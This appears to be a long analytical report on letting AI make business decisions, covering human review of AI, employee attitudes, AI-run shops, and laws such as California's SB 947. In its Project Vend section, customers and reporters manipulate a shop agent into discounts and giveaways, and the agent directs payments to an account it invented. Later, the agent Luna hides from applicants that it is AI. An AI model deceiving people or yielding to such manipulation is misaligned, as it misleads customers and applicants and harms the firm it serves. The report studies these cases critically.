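| The same, where people alone did better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |

One experiment in the collection used AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People identified 81 per cent of birds correctly alone and 90 per cent with AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with AI, so the AI would have been more accurate without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

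Some simple arithmetic shows why checking gets harder as AI improves. Suppose a decision has two possible answers and AI gets a share *e* of them wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the errors, but also overturns a share *f* of the correct answers. She improves accuracy only if

*c·e* > *f*·(1 − *e*)

A reviewer who catches half of an AI's errors can overturn some of its correct answers and still do more good than harm. If the AI is wrong 27 per cent of the time, she can overturn up to 18 per cent of its correct answers, but if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, she can overturn only about 0.5 per cent. A reviewer who improved decisions last year may therefore make them worse this year if the AI has become more accurate, even if she is as good as she was.

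This counts all mistakes equally. If each AI error does 100 times as much harm as a wrong override, the same reviewer could overturn about half of the AI's correct answers and still be worth having. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled mostly measured average performance, so they are weak evidence against checks meant to prevent rare disasters.

They also date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI now outperforms people on more tasks. Newer medical studies have found similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. However, doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone.

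Reviewers can also fail by trusting AI too much, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Explaining the AI's advice may not prevent this. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also covers, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference on average.

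Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and, drawing on this kind of evidence, argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He concluded that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and get democratic approval. A company has no electorate, but it could gather evidence about its oversight by planting known errors among real decisions and measuring *c* and *f* for its own reviewers.

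The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a more hopeful result. In a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases, groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because the two made different mistakes that partly cancelled out. A reviewer who reads the AI's answer first may repeat its mistakes and lose this advantage. Asking her to commit to an answer beforehand keeps her judgement independent, but the metals retailer's salespeople did this and then ignored most of the advice. A firm might do better to collect both judgements separately and combine them by a formula, at least when it can average them, as with forecasts.

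### Skills that fade without practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators gradually lose the skill of controlling a plant by hand once it is automated. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators to watch the system and take over when something goes wrong. The more reliable the automation, the less practice operators get, yet they need their skill most when conditions are unusual. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator.

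Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found possible signs of lost skill among doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28 per cent of the time in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and 22 per cent of the time in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, so the drop wasn't caused by beginners failing to learn. But the study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, and a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Three months is also a surprisingly short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may have become less attentive instead.

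There is less evidence about managers. In the World Economic Forum article on the autonomy paradox, Bader argues that employees who keep accepting AI's answers may lose the ability to recognise exceptions, and that human oversight becomes a formality if managers have to defend every departure from a recommendation. Both claims are plausible, but he gives no measurements.

Loss of skill matters only if someone will need the skill again. A supplier that could switch to a second, independent pricing system in an emergency would have less reason to keep its salespeople in practice. If it relies on people to take over, it should compare their results on the orders they still price without AI with their results in earlier years. It needs this check to delegate safely, however accurate the AI becomes.

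### How employees rate decisions by algorithm

People subject to a decision may object to an algorithm even when it reaches the same result as a manager would. *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) describes an experiment in which 199 adults read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. On a seven-point scale, they rated the fairness of the process at an average of 4.92 when managers chose the workers and 4.21 when an algorithm did. They rated lay-offs as less fair than promotions, but the gap between managers and the algorithm did not differ significantly between the two. Participants thought the algorithm would consider more factors than managers would, but would neglect qualities such as leadership and attitude.

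The largest experiment involved 1,654 employees of a private university, who read about a new way of deciding promotions, lay-offs and pay. The average rating was 3.52 for a human resources team and 3.35 for an algorithm. This difference is statistically significant but tiny. A randomly chosen employee who read about the human team would give a higher rating than one who read about the algorithm only about 53 per cent of the time. Employees cared more about what the process measured, giving it an average rating of 3.58 when it emphasised factors like leadership skills and 3.30 when it emphasised factors like hours worked. All these averages are below the middle of the scale, so employees did not rate the human team highly either.

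The university never introduced the policy, and only about 16 per cent of the staff it contacted responded. Employees who actually lost a job to an algorithm might feel much more strongly, or might care only about the loss.

In another of the experiments, Newman and colleagues presented 189 people with four ways of setting bonuses. Participants considered the process less fair when an algorithm set the bonuses and staff could adjust them by up to 10 per cent than when staff set them and could consult an algorithm. Employees may therefore give a firm little credit for letting managers override an AI's decisions.

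These objections rest partly on a belief about what algorithms can consider. Language models can consider a written description of someone's leadership, which most of the algorithms people had in mind before 2020 could not. But telling people this may not overcome their objections. In another experiment, students read that an algorithm would examine videos in which employees explained their achievements and difficulties. They still rated it less fair than a manager who would examine the same videos (3.87 versus 4.35).

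### Job interviews conducted by AI

Real job applicants have reacted more favourably. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the main results compare 53,660 applicants whom the company randomly assigned to a human interviewer or an AI voice agent. The agent said at the start that it was AI. Human recruiters then reviewed each applicant's interview and test of language and analytical skills, and decided whom to hire.

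Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 8.7 per cent of applicants with a human interviewer received an offer, compared with 9.7 per cent of those with an AI interviewer. The AI group was also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to stay at least a month. About 60 per cent of recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would be worse.

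AI interviews covered more of the required topics on average, which may have given recruiters better information. But recruiters also assessed their own interviews in one group and the AI's in the other, and they may be harsher about conversations they took part in. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6 per cent more likely to still be in the job after a month, whereas if recruiters had merely become more lenient, more of the new employees would probably have left early. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the productivity of the people hired did not fall. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company after the study ended.

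Applicants rated the AI interviews as less natural than human ones, but were about equally likely to recommend the company to a friend. They reported gender discrimination in 3.3 per cent of AI interviews, compared with 6 per cent of human ones. The AI had technical trouble in 7 per cent of interviews, and 5 per cent of applicants ended the conversation because they did not want to talk to AI. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters also took about twice as long to review AI interviews, which reduces the savings.

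In another part of the experiment, applicants could choose their interviewer, and 78 per cent chose AI. This is strong evidence that people don't always want to deal with a person, but it is little evidence about letting AI decide, because applicants knew that a human recruiter would make the decision. Some may have chosen AI because it was available at any hour.

Offering applicants a choice can also harm some of them. Applicants who chose AI had lower test scores on average, so an employer could treat choosing AI as a bad sign. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Reshidi, based on the same experiment, in which weaker applicants end up worse off than under random assignment once employers use this information. This holds even if applicants know that employers will use it. A right to ask for a human interviewer may therefore need a rule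 against employers drawing conclusions from who uses it.

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real technology jobs in the United States, received 3,296 applications and told some applicants that AI would score them. 85 per cent of applicants continued when they only had to confirm their interest, compared with 68 per cent when they had to do a live online interview and 40 per cent when they had to record answers with no interviewer present. Among people asked to record answers, those who expected AI to score them were only 3 percentage points less likely to finish than those who expected a person to. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the true effect could plausibly be as large as 7 points. Applicants seem to have objected much more to recording answers without an interviewer than to being scored by AI.

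The AI's scores were also at least twice as good as recruiters' scores at predicting applicants' careers a year later, such as whether they had found a new job. Avery and colleagues followed applicants on LinkedIn regardless of their scores, so their data, unlike most hiring data, weren't limited to the people an employer chose. However, getting a job somewhere is a rough measure of ability and differs from doing well at a particular firm.

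The AI learned from more than 125,000 interviews rated by human experts, yet it predicted better than the professional recruiters in the study. Similarly, a model of a salesperson can outperform her by being more consistent. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their view of the first answer influenced how they scored the rest.

### Dislike as a reason for a ban

Opinion polls suggest much more resistance than these experiments do. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults in December 2022, 71 per cent opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision and 7 per cent were in favour. About two-thirds would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Yet 47 per cent thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way, while 15 per cent thought it would be worse. In a 2025 survey by Workday, which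 sells software for managing staff, 75 per cent of respondents were comfortable working alongside AI agents but only 30 per cent were comfortable being managed by one.

Several differences between the polls and the experiments could explain the contrast. Filipino applicants for customer service jobs may be keener on AI than the average American, and people who have already applied for a job have a reason to put up with the process. People may also object to AI in general but care less when they deal with a particular system that is polite and available in the evening. If so, attitudes could change quickly with experience, in either direction. A widely reported case of AI dismissing the wrong people could destroy the goodwill built up over years of good interviews.

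Knowing that AI is involved can still change how people behave. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or exploit them. Computer programs were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants learned they were playing against one. A firm whose staff become less cooperative in this way is worse off, even if their objections are mistaken. In the university experiment, employees who read about the algorithm also expected to feel slightly less committed to their employer.

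Such drawbacks support a case-by-case limit. The metals supplier could let AI interview warehouse applicants, keep dismissals with managers because its staff object, and ask the staff again in two years. If they object because they think AI ignores their circumstances, the supplier can test whether it does. None of these experiments involved AI dismissing anyone, so the favourable results from interviews are a poor guide to how staff would react to dismissals by AI.

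A permanent ban needs a stronger reason than dislike, because people can come to accept something they once opposed. A stronger reason would be that employees deserve a decision from someone who understands their loss, but a survey can't show whether that is true. Even if 90 per cent of the warehouse staff were content for AI to decide on dismissals, the firm might still owe a human decision to a worker who wasn't.

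## Reports from businesses that let AI decide

Since 2025 a few businesses have let AI run shops, set prices and manage staff, and have described what happened. A single report can prove that an outcome is possible, such as an agent running a shop at a profit for three months or giving away its stock. But these reports can't show how common either outcome is, because nobody knows how many other firms tried the same thing without reporting it. Ten failures in the news would be alarming if 50 firms had delegated the same decision, but much less so if 50,000 had.

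### An office shop that lost money

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend and the agent Claudius. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

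Claudius lost money, mostly because of how it set prices. According to Anthropic, it offered metal cubes for less than they cost because it had not looked up the cost first. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and changed nothing when a customer pointed this out. Another customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

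Customers also talked Claudius into discounts and free goods, a weakness that the T-shirt experiment later measured in other models. Claudius gave Anthropic's employees 25 per cent off, although they made up almost all of its customers. When an employee questioned this, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", but expected better tools, clearer instructions and newer models to fix many of the mistakes.

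### Better results after many changes

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared in the second phase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly figures, with heavy losses in April and May 2025 and a profit every week from October until the chart ends in December.

By then Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed almost everything about the business:

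- They replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5.
- They gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost.
- They required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.
- They rewrote its instructions, opened shops in New York and London, and added two more agents, a chief executive and a designer of branded goods.

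Anthropic thinks the required checks were among the most useful changes. That is plausible, since Claudius's worst losses came from quoting prices without looking up costs. But the results don't show how much each change contributed. The new model might account for all of the improvement or none of it. Some changes may also work only in combination, since a stock list that shows costs helps only if the model uses it. The Decoder's article credits structure more than raw intelligence, but the evidence doesn't establish which mattered more.

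Claudius's customers, Anthropic's staff, had also started to tire of pressing it for deals, so even the original agent might have lost less money by the autumn.

Anthropic could have separated the model's effect from that of the tools by running four versions of the shop, one for each pairing of the old or new model with the old or new tools. Rotating the versions among its locations each week would have helped even out differences between customers. The result matters to a firm deciding where to set its limits, because the firm might be able to drop some of the required checks if the newer model made the difference, but dropping them could bring back the losses if the checks did.

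### An AI chief executive

Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, to set sales targets and stop Claudius from being too generous. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. Judged only on those two measures, the appointment was a success.

However, Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it refused more than 100. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop revenue, as discounts do. Some of the refunds may have been fair, for example if an order never arrived. But Anthropic suspects the shop started making money in spite of its chief executive.

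Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Their conversations sometimes continued all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

If a shopkeeper proposes a bad deal in 10 per cent of cases, a manager who catches nine in ten of them lets through bad deals in only 1 per cent of cases. But if the manager makes the same mistakes as the shopkeeper, the figure stays at 10 per cent, and the firm has paid for a second agent that catches no bad deals. Spending caps have limits too. The onion contract was illegal, but most caps would have allowed it because it was worth only about $260.

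Even in the second phase, Claudius had less authority than a human shopkeeper. It could set prices, but could not pay suppliers and had to check with a person before every purchase. People also delivered the goods and helped the agents out of awkward situations, such as when Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. An ordinary business that copied the shop would have to pay for this help.

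The profits also depended on who the customers were. Anthropic lent the system to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Most shoppers would not try this, but a few who did could erase an online shop's profits.

### A shop and a café with AI managers

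In 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public. In San Francisco, it signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, opened a café with a budget of about $21,000.

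Mona handled much of the setup well. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor tables, advertised jobs and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was worse at routine ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu.

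An Andon Labs staff member attributed this to the limit on how much text the model can process at once. When an old order drops out of that text, Mona can no longer take it into account. If that is the cause, software that showed Mona its past orders would probably prevent many of these mistakes, as the stock list may have done for Claudius.

By May, the café had taken in more than $5,700 since opening in mid-April and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. Landymore blames needless supplies for the spending, but the newspaper says much of it went on one-time setup costs. The latest report, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), found in November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in. Early sales averaged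 more than $200 a day, so ten customers would have to spend over $20 each to match them. Many of the first customers probably came out of curiosity.

The San Francisco shop had made no profit by August. When the news site SFGate visited in September, it found no customers and a business losing money fast, according to Slashdot.

These results don't show that a person would have done better. New cafés often lose money, and Andon Labs did not give a human manager the same budget in a similar street. The lack of a human comparison also weakens the evidence from the company's successes. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said of the office vending machine that he did not think "humans can do much better", but nobody had a person run a similar machine. Petersson does accept that agents manage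 simple businesses better than complicated ones. In a test at *Fortune* magazine, about 25 journalists sent an agent many requests at once, and it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases that it had not made.

One incident at the San Francisco shop shows a problem with delegation that could easily go unnoticed in a profit figure. Customers there place orders with Luna by telephone. Two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but the employee in the shop couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised it. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken. Allowing the employee to sell mugs would have avoided most of the trouble. The metals supplier would face a similar problem if it let software set every price and no longer allowed its salespeople to quote prices when the software failed.

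### Hiring and dismissal by Luna

Luna had more power over hiring than the AI interviewer in the Philippines, where human recruiters made every decision. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by telephone and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It did not always tell applicants that it was AI unless they asked. It explained that mentioning this in the advertisement would put off good applicants. Luna may have been wrong, because most applicants in the Philippine experiment chose the AI interviewer when they had a choice, though they were not agreeing to work for an AI manager.

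In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, an AI boss had dismissed a human employee for the first time. Perrigo (2026) covered the dismissal for *Time* in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

This was a much smaller step than the headlines suggest. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It had given the employee warnings and extra training, but had taken no action under the contract. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its records for the policy and assess whether the employee was still suited to the job. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

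So Luna only advised the people who made the decision. They had also chosen what to ask Luna and when, which probably made it more likely to recommend dismissal. Petersson said that a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner, so the case is poor evidence that AI managers will be harsher than people. But one lenient agent doesn't show that others will be lenient too.

It is also unclear how Andon Labs decides when to step in. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, the company told *Time* that it intervenes only if the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. But it also intervened when the AI tolerated lateness, which is neither illegal nor unethical. A firm that reports how well AI manages on its own should also report every time people corrected it, so that the AI doesn't get credit for their work.

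Luna manages the shop, but Andon Labs is legally responsible for it. Andon Labs employs the staff, guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection. In the blog post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna claims to "own the outcomes" and writes that if the shop fails, the failure will be its own. But Andon Labs signed the lease and would have to pay any compensation for unfair treatment. This fits Moor's view that people remain responsible for the computers they use.

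The Next Web says that people reviewed the dismissal, but it doesn't mention whether the employee could put their case to them. That would matter to people who think a firm owes its employees a human decision. Ynetnews reports that workers called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

Andon Labs does not expect the protections to last. blooloop quotes the company as saying that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone "for now", and as predicting that people will not be able to stay involved as the technology develops. The company has an interest in that prediction, because it aims to build "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", according to *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of Y Combinator, an investor. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the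 company. Andon Labs has still published many embarrassing failures, which makes its reports more credible than most companies' accounts of their own products. But failures also bring publicity, so the incidents that reach the news may not be typical of the agents' work.

### How large firms set limits

Large firms rarely hand a whole business to one AI agent. They usually divide the work into kinds of decision and set a limit for each. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, from MIT CISR, a business research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how far the data leaves the right answer open. Risk is how much harm a wrong answer would do and how hard it would be to reverse. The paper is based on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in 2025 and 2026.

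Their main example is One NZ, a telephone company in New Zealand that had more than 50 AI agents in early 2026.

| Ambiguity | Risk | Approach | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | AI acts, and a person watches for patterns | Choosing which customers should receive an advertisement |
| Low | High | AI acts within strict limits, and people handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
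| High | Low | People and AI experiment together | Writing ideas for a marketing campaign |
| High | High | People lead, with analysis from AI | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

Suppose a customer asks One NZ's agent for a bigger data plan. The ambiguity is low, because the price list and the customer's contract determine the price. The risk is high, because One NZ's leaders have decided that the company must never get a customer's price wrong. Under the matrix, the agent may therefore make the change, but only within strict limits.

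MIT CISR then divides the decision into framing, acting and learning. Leaders frame it by deciding what the agent may change and which errors they will not accept. The agent acts, and people handle the cases it can't. A named person is responsible for learning from the results and has the authority to change the system. One NZ first tries each agent on a small group of customers and gives every agent a named owner in the business. The chief financial officer owned the agent that reconciled the company's accounts.

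A small trial can't show that an agent never gets a price wrong. If the agent changed 500 customers' plans without an error, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, or up to almost 600 wrong prices in 100,000 changes a year. Ordinary software that checks every price against the price list would be better protection than a longer trial. Human staff also misquote prices, so One NZ should check their prices the same way.

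One NZ's rule sets a strict requirement for the result but, unlike a fixed ban on AI pricing, does not specify who must decide.

The matrix is harder to apply to the metals supplier, which has no price list. A quote for 117 pounds of aluminium is ambiguous because several prices would be reasonable. Considered alone, it is also low-risk, since the firm can lose only a few hundred dollars, so the supplier could experiment freely. But if the same software prices every order, a consistent mistake could cost a large share of a year's profit, so adopting it is high-risk. A firm that classified only individual quotes could delegate its whole pricing policy without treating that as a strategic decision.

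The matrix also leaves out how well AI performs compared with people, but its limits are still changing in practice. One NZ may give its marketing agents more freedom as staff gain confidence in them, and it has gradually automated more of its network management, even though that work is in the category that people are supposed to lead. Confidence can grow through familiarity as well as evidence, so the company could write down beforehand what results would justify giving an agent more authority.

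Dismissals show another gap in the matrix, which classifies decisions by how likely and how serious errors would be. Dismissing an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, under a clear attendance policy, involves little ambiguity but high risk. The matrix would put that decision in the same category as changing a customer's telephone plan, so AI could make it within strict limits. Anyone who believes that employees are owed a human decision would reject that conclusion, even if the AI's decision was correct.

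The interviews show how some executives think about limits, but not whether firms that use the matrix do better. Nine companies are too few to represent business as a whole, and One NZ approved some of the material about itself. Executives also have reasons to say more about their successes than their failures. For example, One NZ's agents resolve more than 60 per cent of the questions customers ask in its app, but that figure doesn't measure how many answers were right.

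### AI directors and chief executives

Some organisations have given AI a formal post. In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced that an AI system called SKAI had become a voting member of its board. The fund holds the state's stakes in companies that run the railways and produce oil and uranium, so its board makes decisions of national importance.

SKAI can't make any of those decisions alone, because it has one vote among several. On a board of nine that decides by simple majority, its vote changes the result only when the other eight split evenly. If those eight voted independently and each was equally likely to vote for or against, this would happen 27 per cent of the time. If each instead had a 90 per cent chance of voting in favour, it would happen about once in 200 votes. Boards tend to agree on most decisions, so the lower figure is probably closer.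 There seems to be no published case in which SKAI's vote decided the outcome.

SKAI may have more influence through its analysis than through its vote. If the other directors read its assessment of an investment before discussing it, and none has time to make their own, SKAI could have real authority over a decision that passes unanimously, and the voting record would not show it. To check for this, the fund could ask directors to write down their views before they see SKAI's assessment, then count how often they change them.

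An AI's title can reveal little about its power, as an older case shows. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board. Its managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later described VITAL as an observer, but said the board had agreed not to make an investment unless the program supported it. If the board kept to that agreement, VITAL could block any investment despite having no vote. It may therefore have had more power as an observer than SKAI has as a director, since SKAI apparently has no veto.

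A veto is also less dangerous for an investment firm to delegate than the power to spend. If VITAL wrongly rejected a company, the firm missed a profit, but VITAL could not make the firm lose money on an investment the human directors opposed. The metals supplier could copy this arrangement by letting software block quotes below cost while salespeople set other prices.

In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon Websoft named a program called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of one of its subsidiaries. The company said part of the program's role was to supply data and analysis for daily decisions, which sounds more like advising than deciding. Seymour Cash ran only a few vending machines, but it provides better evidence about an AI chief executive than Tang Yu does because Anthropic published how often it approved and refused requests. A title such as director or chief executive may have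 legal consequences, but it doesn't show which decisions took effect because the AI made them.

### Automatic dismissal notices at Amazon

Amazon's warehouses track how fast each employee works. In a 2018 letter to the US National Labor Relations Board, which The Verge published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the system automatically generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors". About 300 full-time employees at a Baltimore warehouse had lost their jobs for low productivity in roughly a year. That is around one in eight of the roughly 2,500 full-time employees the warehouse had when The Verge published the letter.

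Amazon denied that an automatic system dismisses people. It said that supervisors can override the process and that employees receive coaching before they lose their jobs.

Each statement suited Amazon's purpose at the time. The letter responded to a former employee who said the company had dismissed him for activity that labour law protects. If software had generated the termination without a supervisor's involvement, no supervisor could have used it to punish him. When The Verge asked about automatic dismissals, the company had a reason to emphasise the supervisors' role instead.

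The statements can also both be true. The system may generate a termination notice without consulting anyone, and a supervisor may then be able to stop it. In that case the firm has delegated the decision, because the dismissal takes effect unless a person objects. How much this protects employees depends on what the supervisors do. The 300 dismissals don't show how many other notices supervisors cancelled, or whether they investigated carefully or gave approval as hurriedly as Cigna's doctors did.

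An employer could settle the matter by publishing how many notices its system generated, how many its supervisors cancelled and how long they spent on each. These figures would not show whether the dismissals were justified. A low number of cancellations could mean the system was accurate or supervisors were afraid to contradict it. To find out which, the employer could have someone independent investigate a random sample of notices, including cancelled ones, without knowing the supervisors' decisions.

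## Laws that reserve decisions for people

From 1 July 2027, California's Senate Bill 947 will forbid employers to rely solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that a federation of unions sponsored it and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

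European law contains similar restrictions. The laws differ in how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as automated, and very few take into account how well AI performs.

### California's two bills

Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, on 13 October 2025. State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote both SB 7 and the later law, SB 947. Both ban employers from relying solely on a system to dismiss or discipline workers, and require a person to review the decision if the employer relies "primarily" on a system. The table compares the two, using the California Legislature's *Bill Text* (2025) for SB 7 and CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) for the later law.

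| | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | To affected workers and job applicants | None |
| Customer ratings | Never the only or main input for a decision about work | No specific limit |
| Reviewer's task | Review the output and any other relevant information | Corroborate the decision, using the system's own data or other information |
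| If the reviewer finds the output wrong | No rule | The employer may not use the output |
| Worker's access to data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | On the employer, once someone shows that it used a system for the decision |

In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that applied even to innocuous tools. He also thought the limit on customer ratings would stop employers from using them to reward good staff. McNerney dropped both provisions.

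The legislature narrowed the new bill further before passing it. In June 2026 the bill still covered independent contractors, and Uber and Lyft were among its opponents. The signed law covers only employees, so it does not protect a self-employed driver who loses access to an app.

The June draft also required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation. Under the signed law, the reviewer may corroborate the decision using the same data the software used. Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner has a failing battery and misses a quarter of the items he picks. The software rates him as slow, and the reviewer confirms the rating from the scanner log, which contains the same error. SB 7 would have required the reviewer to look for other information, but only if any existed.

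SB 947 is stricter than SB 7 about what happens after the review. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Under SB 7, an employer could have read the evidence against a dismissal and dismissed the worker anyway.

A few prohibitions in SB 947 apply no matter what a reviewer does. For example, an employer may not use a system to infer an employee's religion or disability. It also may not use one to predict who will exercise a legal right, such as joining a union, and then punish them for it.

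The ban on sole reliance leaves out many decisions that affect workers. The committee's analysis describes cameras in delivery vans that marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, which cost some drivers their bonuses. SB 947 would require a human check only if losing a bonus counts as discipline. The analysis also mentions a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it had learned to exclude women. The new ban does not apply to hiring, but discrimination law covers that case.

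### Objections from business

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, reported an industry claim that SB 7 could cost businesses more than $1 billion. That estimate is a poor guide to the cost of SB 947, because SB 7 would have required notices about a much wider range of software. After the veto of SB 7, CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, said that businesses were ready to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach". It then opposed the narrower SB 947, again because of compliance costs and penalties.

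The complaint about vagueness is more convincing, because neither bill defines "primarily". Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* notes that there is no clear guidance on where relying primarily on a system becomes relying solely on it. It is just as unclear where relying partly on a system becomes relying primarily on it. If a supervisor reads a system's score, looks through the employee's file for five minutes and agrees with the score, she may or may not have relied primarily on the system. This matters because the employer has to prove its case once someone shows that it used a system for the decision. The safest response is to corroborate every such decision and notify the employee, even though the law doesn't cover some of these cases.

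The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, objected that the definition of an automated system was too broad. The definition covers any process derived from data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially affects people. A formula that ranks warehouse staff by speed could count, even though few people would call it AI. The breadth makes sense if the aim is to prevent unchecked dismissals, since an employer relying on a crude formula can dismiss the wrong person as easily as one relying on a language model.

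The alliance also argued that California already had rules on the subject. Under regulations from the state's privacy agency, businesses must tell people before using technology that replaces human decision-making in matters such as hiring and dismissal, and must usually let them opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. Businesses have to comply from 1 January 2027, six months before SB 947 takes effect. When Newsom vetoed SB 7, he said the state should first see how well these regulations worked, but he signed SB 947 before it could have done so.

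The two sets of rules do cover different situations, though. The agency's main requirements don't apply if a person is properly involved, which means that the person:

- knows how to interpret the system's output
- analyses it along with other relevant information
- has the authority to change the decision.

SB 947 also covers decisions in which such a person is involved but the employer still relies mainly on the software. The agency considered covering those decisions but decided not to. The legislature had a reason to disagree, since there is evidence that reviewers often trust AI too much.

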